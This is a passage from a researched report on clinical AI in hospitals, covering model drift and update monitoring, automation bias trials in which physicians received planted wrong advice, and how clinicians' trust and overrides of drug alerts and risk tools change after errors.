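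Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly and needed a quarter of the computing. Retraining less often than monthly made the bed forecasts significantly worse. This is encouraging evidence that drift can be controlled, but the task was unusually favourable. The hospital knows within hours or days whether it has admitted a child, so new training data arrive quickly, whereas the VA has to wait 90 days for each outcome. The Perth study was also only a simulation, so no one could change the outcomes by acting on the model's predictions.

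### Treatment can hide a correct prediction

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, correct ones can start to look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 100 would develop organ failure without extra treatment. Another 20 cases would occur among the 900 unflagged patients. Nurses respond to the flags and prevent 20 of the 30 cases.

| | If nobody acted on the flags | After treatment |
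|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with organ failure | 30 | 10 |
| Unflagged patients with organ failure | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 33% |

The model has prevented 20 cases, but its measured sensitivity has almost halved. A manager who saw only the right-hand column might switch the model off. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that this distortion grows as the model becomes more successful.

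They propose correcting for the cases that treatment prevented. For PPV, the correction is:

True PPV = observed PPV − (change in outcome rate caused by the tool ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the tool lowers the outcome rate by 20 cases per 1,000 patients, or 0.02, and flags a tenth of patients. The true PPV is 0.10 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10), which gives the original 30%. The method worked well in simulations, but a real hospital does not know how many cases it prevented and has to estimate the effect of treatment from its records. It can never be sure that it has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients.

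Hiding the scores for a random group of patients would avoid the problem, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once the tool is part of normal care. A silent trial before launch, like the one in Boston, avoids that difficulty but cannot detect drift that begins later.

With sepsis, the distortion can also go the other way. A common research definition counts a patient as having suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help the patient meet the definition, so that the alert is counted as correct. The researchers who tested Epic's second version acknowledge this risk, although sepsis rates at their four sites did not change noticeably after the switch.

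Retraining can make the problem worse. In the example, a model retrained on the treated patients would learn that patients like them have a 10% risk instead of 30%. It might then stop flagging them, and the nurses would stop preventing their organ failure. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. These need either trial data or careful adjustment for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

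### Watching the inputs and blocking bad updates

A hospital that cannot wait for outcomes can check whether the model's inputs have changed, or use an earlier outcome as a warning. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking how well it predicts survival at five days. However, this check can miss a problem if the model still predicts early deaths well but has become worse at predicting later ones.

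*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki et al., 2026) describes software that monitors inputs and decides whether an updated model may replace the current one. For each input, the software measures the largest gap between the old and new distributions. If 50% of last year's potassium results were below 4.0 and 62% of this month's are, the gap at that point is 12 percentage points. The software combines the tests on all the inputs into a drift score from 0 to 1.

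The researchers tested the score on real sepsis data from patients at a second hospital. With batches of 100 patients, the score never reached its lower warning level of 0.30. It reached that level in 11% of batches of 200 and in every batch of 500 or more. It raised no false alarms on new patients from the original hospital. An intensive care unit that admits 20 patients a week would need about six months to collect 500, so a small hospital could use a drifting model for months before the monitor raised a warning.

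AEGIS compares each update with fixed limits. In the sepsis demonstration, these were:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject the update | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Ask clinicians to review it | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the original model's |
| Approve it with conditions | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Raise an alarm about the model already in use | Drift score above 0.90, or poor results from that model on the new patients |

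The original model had a sensitivity of 72.3%. When an update lowered this to 70.2%, AEGIS sent the update for review. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the training data, sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected the update. A hospital without such a check might have installed that update automatically.

The rules can also give odd results. AEGIS approved an update with a sensitivity of 69.7%, lower than that of the update it had sent for review. It had also raised an alarm about the model in use. Afdideh and colleagues reason that a problem with the current model strengthens the case for replacing it. That makes sense if the new model is better, but many hospitals would want a doctor to look at both models.

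The paper describes its limits as illustrative and reports that no hospital has used the system on patients. A sensitivity floor of 65% would allow a model that misses a third of sepsis cases. The input check also cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to the outcome. If earlier antibiotics lower the risk associated with a given temperature, for example, the recorded temperatures may look the same as before.

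### How many hospitals monitor at all

In ONC's 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of them. At another 18%, the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology did not know whether it did. The remaining hospitals, about 3%, said they did neither.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but included more kinds of model, and found that 53% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models. Neither figure measures how good the monitoring was. A yearly AUC check and a daily check of every input would both count, but the yearly check would have missed most of the drift in Perth.

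ONC found that 74% of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Lawday, the quality officer in Virginia, thinks most organisations may have no one clearly responsible for continuing to monitor it. Both can be true, because a committee that approves a model may not expect to review it months later.

Researchers also give hospitals little guidance on monitoring. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of sepsis prediction models and found only one that set out plans for monitoring the model in use.

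### When a vendor replaces a language model

Hospitals are adding language models to this workload. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had one in their record system, and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year. Among hospitals with predictive models, those already using a language model were hardly more likely than the rest to monitor most of their predictive models. About 54% did so, judging from figures from Everson and colleagues.

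There is much less evidence on drift in hospital language models than in risk scores. The Stanford and Mount Sinai evaluations each give an overall error rate, which cannot show whether errors are becoming more or less common. In tests outside hospitals, GPT-5 made fewer ordinary errors than GPT-4o but accepted more false details. A hospital that switched to GPT-5 might therefore see fewer errors overall, but its summaries might repeat more of the mistakes in old notes.

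Drift is also harder to measure in a language model. Hospitals can eventually check a sepsis prediction against the patient's outcome, even if treatment has altered that outcome, but a chart summary has no outcome to check it against. Comparing current notes with earlier ones would not reveal drift caused by a vendor's change to the model, because the notes themselves have not changed.

The hospital therefore has to pay people to check the output. Suppose 5% of the old model's summaries contain a serious error and 10% of the new one's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would need to check about 430 summaries from each model. At 20 minutes each, that is almost 290 hours of work for one update. Running both models on the same charts should reduce the number, but the hospital can do this only if it still has access to the old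 model.

The vendor is in a better position to test a new model, since it can do so once for all its customers and knows when the change will happen. FDA does not review such changes to exempt summarisers, so a hospital that wants a warning has to ask for one in its contract.

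## Do clinicians catch the errors?

If clinicians reliably caught a tool's mistakes, a hospital could safely use a fairly unreliable tool. Suppose one summariser makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 summaries, and doctors catch nine. Another makes a serious error in two of every 100, and doctors catch neither. The first tool leaves one error in the patients' records and the second leaves two.

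Supporters of a risk-based standard rely most on clinicians to catch the tool's errors, while supporters of the strict standard expect this review to fail. People who compare AI with unaided clinicians count a missed error against the tool, but they accept that better decisions in other cases can outweigh it.

### Trained doctors given wrong advice

Researchers usually test for automation bias by planting errors in a tool's advice and seeing whether doctors follow it. Qazi and colleagues did this in a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026). All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically.

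Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

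| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also had three cases with correct advice. If its doctors matched the first group on those three, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors never saw the errors. If the doctors who didn't consult it also matched the first group, a rough estimate is that those who read wrong advice were right about half the time, compared with nine times in ten for doctors with unaltered advice.

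Everyone in the trial had 20 hours of training, so the trial cannot show whether training helped, only that 20 hours was not enough. The trial used invented patients and a tool that was wrong half the time, which no hospital would buy. GPT-4o's age matters less here than it would in a test of the model, because the researchers chose the errors.

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

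Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor may also follow a mistaken colleague or an outdated textbook. The trial could not rule this out, because it compared wrong advice from ChatGPT only with correct advice from ChatGPT. Researchers would need another group of doctors who received the same wrong recommendations but believed that a human expert had written them. If those doctors made fewer mistakes, the AI label would be partly to blame. Adding a group with no advice would show whether doctors with a faulty tool do worse than doctors without one, a question that matters more to supporters of the comparison view.

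*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how physicians used diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. The researchers gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with advice that was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system. Wrong advice made both groups of physicians less accurate, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy.

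Radiologists rated the advice as lower quality when they thought it came from AI, but this did not protect them from its errors. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who say they are sceptical of a tool will catch its mistakes. Responses also varied widely between individuals. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times, compared with 17% and 42% of the other physicians.

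Doctors can also give AI too little weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 Danish family doctors to estimate the chance that patients in written cases had a urinary infection. The doctors then revised their estimates after seeing a result from either an AI tool or a dipstick, a common urine test. The researchers told them that each method had 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less for the AI result than for the dipstick result, and about a third effectively ignored the AI result.

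With those figures, a positive result should raise a 50% chance of infection to 67%, and a negative result should lower it to 25%. The doctors gave a negative dipstick result more weight than a positive one but didn't do the same with AI results, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. The AI's results were as accurate as the dipstick's, so the error was in how the doctors used them.

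Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that doctors are not especially gullible about AI. But doctors still miss the errors, so this does little to make their review a reliable safeguard. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors tend to ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves, and that they can discuss the answer. Software may give its advice before the doctor has formed an opinion.

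### Experience and convincing writing

Experienced doctors are better at resisting wrong advice, at least on X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

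| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. They could see the whole mammogram, so they did not need to search a long record for the evidence.

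Junior clinicians also struggle to catch errors in generated text. In a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, they detected only 15.8% of hallucinations and did no better when the stakes were higher. The second result is a problem for hospitals that expect staff to check a digoxin dose more carefully than a routine reminder. Senior doctors might catch more, but teaching hospitals often leave discharge paperwork to juniors, who may therefore be the ones reviewing the drafts.

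A convincing explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made students less accurate than those who saw no explanation, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

Specialists also struggled to spot errors when they had only the text to judge by. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5, two with accurate claims and two with deliberately false ones. The physicians said they would act on the accurate abstracts in 31 of 40 readings and on the false ones in 23 of 40.

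Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.35, with a plausible range from 0.98 to 1.85. That range includes 1, which would mean the physicians were equally willing to act on true and false claims, so they may have been unable to tell the abstracts apart. They gave true and false abstracts almost the same marks for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar.

The study measured what doctors said they would do, and 80 ratings is a small sample. A false claim about research is also harder to recognise than a false claim about a patient the doctor has just examined. But users of a tool that summarises medical studies are in much the same position as these doctors unless they open the studies themselves.

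### Editing drafts about real patients

Doctors catch errors better when they know the patient and have the evidence close at hand. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department. For 153 children going home, the researchers randomly chose whether the discharge documents were assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. They analysed 117 cases, 58 with AI drafts.

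Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). An invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrong expansion is easier to miss because it replaces an abbreviation that is in the notes. In Mrs Hale's chart, a cardiologist might write "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and a model might expand it to multiple sclerosis.

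Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. But only 58 of those records were AI-drafted, so the true rate for AI-drafted records could still be as high as about 5%. Families in both groups understood their instructions equally well.

Residents (doctors in specialist training) at NYU Langone, a New York health system, edited drafts under more pressure. For *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), Small, Austrian and colleagues chose 100 hospital stays at random and had Epic's tool summarize each one. Ten residents then edited these summaries and the ones doctors had originally written, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary.

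The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI versions and 44.8% in the doctors' versions. Senior physicians, also unaware of who had written what, then made 200 comparisons of the edited pairs. They rated the AI versions as more complete, and their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly. They preferred the doctors' version for avoiding invented or wrong content in 52 comparisons, preferred the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in 129. The preference for the doctors' version was only slight in 43 of the 52.

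Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better, which is plausible since they were more complete. But the result also means a hospital cannot judge a tool's accuracy by how little its doctors edit the drafts. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the study does not show whether the residents caught a smaller share of the AI's errors or had more of them to catch.

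Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that subtle errors may have been harder to spot because the reviewers had little time to read and did not know the patients. A doctor who had treated the patient all week would probably catch more. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not process a whole record at once, so it had to summarise earlier summaries. This step often put events in the wrong order, and newer models no longer need it.

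Edited AI drafts can still be better than notes doctors write alone. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI drafts they edited scored 4.38 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for notes they wrote themselves, and were also more complete. This supports the comparison view, because the final note matters more to the next doctor than the share of errors the editor caught. However, the edited notes were slightly less complete than the raw drafts (4.23 against 4.34), so the physicians seem to have removed some useful content.

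An older example is software that reads heart tracings. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of tracings in which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians probably rejected the other wrong readings because a trained doctor can check a tracing in about a minute.

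### Warning cues, source links and other remedies

A warning on doubtful answers could direct doctors' attention to the ones that need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

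Half of the physicians also received two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without them (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is the best evidence that an interface can reduce automation bias, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* lists the primary outcome as how often physicians uncritically accepted wrong recommendations. A gain in the reasoning score cannot be converted directly into a change in that rate. The physicians also received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

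The planted errors may have made the cues look better than they would on a ward. A language model can often spot a serious error inserted into another model's answer. But if an ambiguous note misleads ChatGPT, it may also mislead the three checking models, and the doctor would see a wrong answer marked green. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, about a third of visits with a green verdict on treatment still contained a treatment error. A hospital should therefore test how often green answers are wrong before it shows the colours to doctors.

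Asking doctors to enter a diagnosis before the software shows its own may also help. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu reports that people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first, and that explanations shown first affected physicians particularly strongly. Entering a diagnosis first would work for Mrs Hale's pneumonia, but not for a summary of a chart the doctor has not read.

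Every fact in NYU Langone's AI summaries now links to the original note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. William Small, who led the study there, also wants users to know which types of error AI makes and that it can convince them a wrong statement is correct. The links make checking a statement faster, but a doctor still has to suspect it is wrong before opening its link.

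The paediatric trial suggests a simpler fix for wrongly expanded abbreviations. If doctors miss most of them, the hospital can stop the model from expanding abbreviations, or let it expand only those in a reviewed table. Doctors would then have fewer errors to catch, whereas more training would still rely on them to notice errors that most of them overlook.

### How many errors get through

The risk that remains after review is a simple product:

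Errors left after review = errors in the output × share that reviewers miss

Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations in about 0.65% of sentences. At that rate, a hospital that generates 200 notes a day, each 50 sentences long, would have about 65 major hallucinations a day before review. How many remain after review depends heavily on which study's reviewers the hospital's doctors resemble.

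| Reviewers and type of error | Share missed | Left each day, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric emergency doctors, unsupported additions | 18% | 12 |
| Clinicians reading heart tracings, false diagnoses | 25% | 16 |
| Paediatric emergency doctors, wrong abbreviations | 73% | 47 |
| Junior clinicians, hallucinations | 84% | 55 |

The same calculation shows how much review by doctors can loosen the reliability requirement. Without review, the hospital needed a tool that makes at most one major hallucination per 5,000 sentences to keep affected notes to about 1 in 100. If doctors catch 82% of these errors, the limit loosens to one per 900 sentences or so. If they catch only 15.8%, it is about one per 4,200, which is almost as strict as the limit without review.

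None of these rows predicts the results at a particular hospital. The lowest share missed is based on only 22 errors, so chance could have made it much higher or lower. The error rate comes from GPT-4 in mock consultations, and a newer model should do better. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, since the obvious ones are likely to disappear first.

Doctors may become less careful as a tool improves. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 10% of its summaries and doctors miss a fifth of these errors, leaving errors in 2% of summaries. A new version cuts the error rate to 1%, but doctors now see so few errors that they stop checking closely and miss four fifths of them, leaving errors in 0.8% of summaries. The vendor can truthfully advertise a tenfold improvement, but the risk to patients has fallen only by a factor of 2.5.

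Trials with planted errors cannot measure this effect well, because participants see more mistakes in an hour than a doctor with a good tool might see in a month. A hospital will get a more realistic figure if it plants known errors only occasionally during normal work and removes them before anyone signs. It could also save each original draft and compare it with the signed version, as Yesil recommends, to find the errors that doctors left in.

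Neither method helps when an alert fails to appear, as happened with the thyroid reminders at Brigham and Women's. Clinicians miss nearly all faults of this kind, so their review removes almost none of the risk.

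## How errors change clinicians' trust and decisions

The errors that clinicians notice can also put patients at risk. A nurse who has answered eleven false sepsis alarms may not hurry to the twelfth, even if it is right. One argument for the strict standard is that unexpected errors destroy trust in this way and lead clinicians to ignore good advice. The evidence is mixed, because clinicians also keep following tools that are often wrong.

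### Trust and reliance can move separately

Researchers can ask a doctor how much she trusts a sepsis model, but to measure her reliance on it they have to observe what she does when it raises an alert. Most researchers only ask about trust. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of these, 41 used people's ratings of their own trust, 17 observed behaviour such as overrides, and only six measured whether trust matched the AI's accuracy.

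People's trust ratings can be poor predictors of their actions. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short invented cases each, with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation for every case. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale, and then learned whether it was right.

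| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 568 | 112 |
| Wrong recommendations | 374 | 374 |

After adjusting for other factors, trust was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, yet participants accepted half of the wrong ones. They made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation. The rejections include 50 decisions participants did not record in time. Nurses do not normally diagnose patients by themselves, so the results may not apply to doctors.

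Strong and colleagues argue that designers should aim for trust that matches a tool's reliability, so that clinicians use it when it is likely to help and question it when it is not. In the earlier sepsis example, the tool's flags were right far more often in the emergency department than on the ward. A nurse who works in both places should therefore trust flags on the ward less, though she should still check the patient.

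Even studies that observe behaviour may record too little of it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers usually treat reliance as a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the sepsis model flags Mrs Hale, and her doctor decides against antibiotics but orders a blood test and comes back in an hour. A study that counted only prescriptions would record that he ignored the alert, even though it changed her care. Similarly, a doctor given a wrong diagnosis by a tool might order a test that reveals the right one.

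Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measuring trust and reliance, but in more realistic settings where clinicians can follow part of a recommendation or use it for another purpose. Their position paper does not estimate how often partial reliance occurs. Their argument is still a reason for caution about override rates and about the acceptance figures from Choudhury and colleagues, whose participants could only accept or reject recommendations.

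### What happens to trust after an error

Strong and colleagues report that trust collapsed in some studies after users saw errors, even when the AI performed within expected bounds. They cite *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), but neither is good evidence for that claim.

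Rainey and colleagues asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant received three examinations, first without help, then with a coloured map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and a confidence figure. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers.

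This moderate fall in trust was justified, because the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study and gave one of its wrong diagnoses with 99.3% confidence. The researchers had deliberately chosen a system that did well in the laboratory but poorly on hospital images. Sixteen participants gave no final trust rating, so the averages before and after do not cover exactly the same people.

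Nobody told the participants the correct diagnoses, and their own answers were right only about half the time before they saw any AI output. Some may therefore have lost trust in the AI because it disagreed with them, even when it was right. Hospital staff could react the same way to a good tool if they never find out whether they or the tool were right.

Festor and colleagues observed 38 intensive care doctors who treated simulated patients with sepsis and received safe or unsafe dose recommendations. They recorded what the doctors did but did not report whether trust rose or fell during the session, so the study is better evidence about unsafe decisions than about a collapse in trust.

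In one series of cases in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the first four recommendations, which were all correct, and then dropped to 3.6 at the first wrong one. Participants gave the 3.6 rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so they probably just found it less convincing.

The later cases better show how known errors affect trust. In the first series, trust fell by about 0.06 points per case, or 1.1 points from the first case to the last, after adjusting for whether each recommendation was correct. In a second series, with different cases and a 45-second time limit, trust did not fall measurably. By the end, both groups had learned that the AI was wrong more than half the time, so a larger fall would have been reasonable.

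Choudhury and colleagues cite experiments by Yang and others with other kinds of automation. These suggest that users adjust their trust from one interaction to the next and react particularly strongly to failures. Whether clinicians do the same probably depends on how easily they can recognise a failure.

### One surprise or several expected errors

None of these studies compared one unexpected error with several that users had been warned about. The unexpected error could plausibly reduce trust more, because users would learn more about the tool from it.

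Suppose a doctor has checked 100 summaries of typed notes and found one error, so he puts the error rate at 1%. The next one contains an invented stroke. He now has two errors in 101 summaries, and his estimate doubles to about 2%. If he suspects the vendor has changed the model, he may lose even more confidence, because the error rate in the earlier summaries may no longer apply.

If the error instead comes from a scanned letter, and the tool showed its usual notice that it cannot read scans, he learns nothing new about typed notes. His estimate for them stays at 1%, even after five such errors.

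Clinicians may not reason like this. A doctor who keeps receiving incomplete summaries, each with a notice, might stop using the tool because it wastes his time, even though he knows exactly when it fails. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same summaries, including some with errors, and warning only one group about scans. They would need to measure both trust and whether doctors still used the correct summaries.

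### Why doctors override most drug alerts

The University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium use software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. To override the most severe warnings, a doctor has to type a reason and enter a password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 of these warnings in two years, of which doctors overrode 88.2%.

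Most of the overrides seem to have been correct. Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed 14,320 overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8%. They sent doctors recommendations about the other 453, roughly four a week, and the doctors accepted 79%.

Half of the warnings concerned two blood thinners. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days before or after each prescription, whether or not the patient would take them together. If Mrs Hale's hospital used this rule, a doctor who stopped her blood thinner tablets on Monday and started injections on Thursday would get a severe warning about a combination she never received. The reason Leuven's doctors gave most often was that the patient was not taking both drugs.

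Another third of the warnings concerned pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors sometimes overrode these warnings because an ECG was normal or they were already monitoring the patient. A doctor who takes the risk seriously and orders another ECG still counts as overriding the warning, even though this response is the kind of partial reliance that Sivaraman and colleagues describe.

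Some overrides were mistakes, and the override rate gives little sign of where they were.

| Drug combination | Warnings overridden | Reviewed overrides that led to a pharmacist's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A factor Xa inhibitor, a type of blood thinner, with another blood thinner | 92% | 1% of 7,216 |
| Certain statins with certain macrolide antibiotics | 87% | 13% of 477 |
| Valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, with a carbapenem antibiotic | 89% | 16% of 63 |
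| A drug that the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down, with one that increases this enzyme | 92% | 18% of 107 |

Doctors dismissed the first and last kinds of warning equally often, although pharmacists intervened far more often after the last. We would expect this if doctors had learned from many needless warnings to dismiss useful ones too. The study does not prove this, because it did not track how individual doctors' responses changed as they saw more false alarms. Some of the rarer combinations also have few reviewed overrides.

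Doctors overrode 88% of all warnings, but the share of valid warnings they dismissed appears to be much lower. If the unreviewed overrides resembled the reviewed ones, about 1,070 of the 33,888 overrides were mistaken. Doctors initially accepted the other 4,521 warnings. If all of those were valid, doctors dismissed 19% of about 5,590 valid warnings. If only half were valid, they dismissed 32%. Either share is concerning, but far less so than 88% would be.

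In a survey of Leuven's doctors with 173 usable replies, 88% rated the software moderately to very useful, and almost half had changed a prescription because of a warning in the previous three months. Only about one in ten of the doctors invited replied, and those who did may have been more interested in the software than the rest. Even so, a hospital can have a high override rate and still have many doctors who value the alerts.

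When asked to name the least useful type of warning, 36% of those who answered chose the blood thinner warning, which was the most common type. When asked for the most useful, 31% chose it. Switching it off would remove many false warnings but also lose those in which patients really were taking both drugs. Van De Sijpe and colleagues instead recommend setting a suitable time window for each drug pair and using patient data such as heart tracings to reduce false warnings.

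### When trust falls too little

Doctors can also keep following a tool when they have evidence that it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of them "highly sensitive" to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

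The labels meant nothing, because the drug worked equally well or badly in both groups. After the last patient, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was:

Effectiveness = % who recover with the drug − % who recover without it

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive", so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. The 105 physicians gave average ratings of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. They treated 89% of the labelled patients and 56% of the others, which left many patients without a useful drug because of the label.

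These physicians also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint. The researchers asked only once, at the end, so it is unknown whether trust had fallen. Physicians who rated the AI higher did not treat patients significantly more often or follow the labels more closely. A hospital that surveyed its staff to find who relied too heavily on a tool might therefore identify the wrong people.

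In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they had the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The 118 physicians rated it at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. Vinas and colleagues did not ask this group about the AI's reliability. The treatment rates help explain why the physicians did not discover the truth. For each label, the average physician would have seen roughly the following:

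| AI's label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Less sensitive | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

Because physicians followed the AI's labels, they saw twice as many recoveries after treatment among the "highly sensitive" patients, which seemed to confirm that the AI was right. They needed to compare these with recoveries among untreated patients to discover that the drug had no effect, but they had left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

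The task was artificial because the physicians had only a label and an outcome, whereas a doctor who treats a real patient knows something about the disease and can check the patient's history. Physicians have resisted bad advice better in other settings. Columbia DBMI describes research in which convincing but wrong AI explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

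People can lower their trust only in response to errors they see. Doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital had no reason to lose trust when thyroid reminders were disappearing, but they complained at once when an upgrade produced absurd ones. Visible false alarms can make clinicians trust a tool less, while unseen failures, which may be more dangerous, leave their trust intact. This supports the strict standard's emphasis on hidden errors, but for a different reason than the claim that every surprise destroys trust.

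### What clinicians say about AI

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly in intensive care and emergency medicine. Of these, 79% said that understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust, and the same share thought that overreliance could put patients at risk. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

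Their trust also depended on how ill the patient was. Three quarters of respondents would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would trust it for a critically ill patient in intensive care. This fits the middle view. But 61% of respondents had never used AI in clinical practice, and the situations in the survey were imagined, so the answers reflect expectations more than experience.

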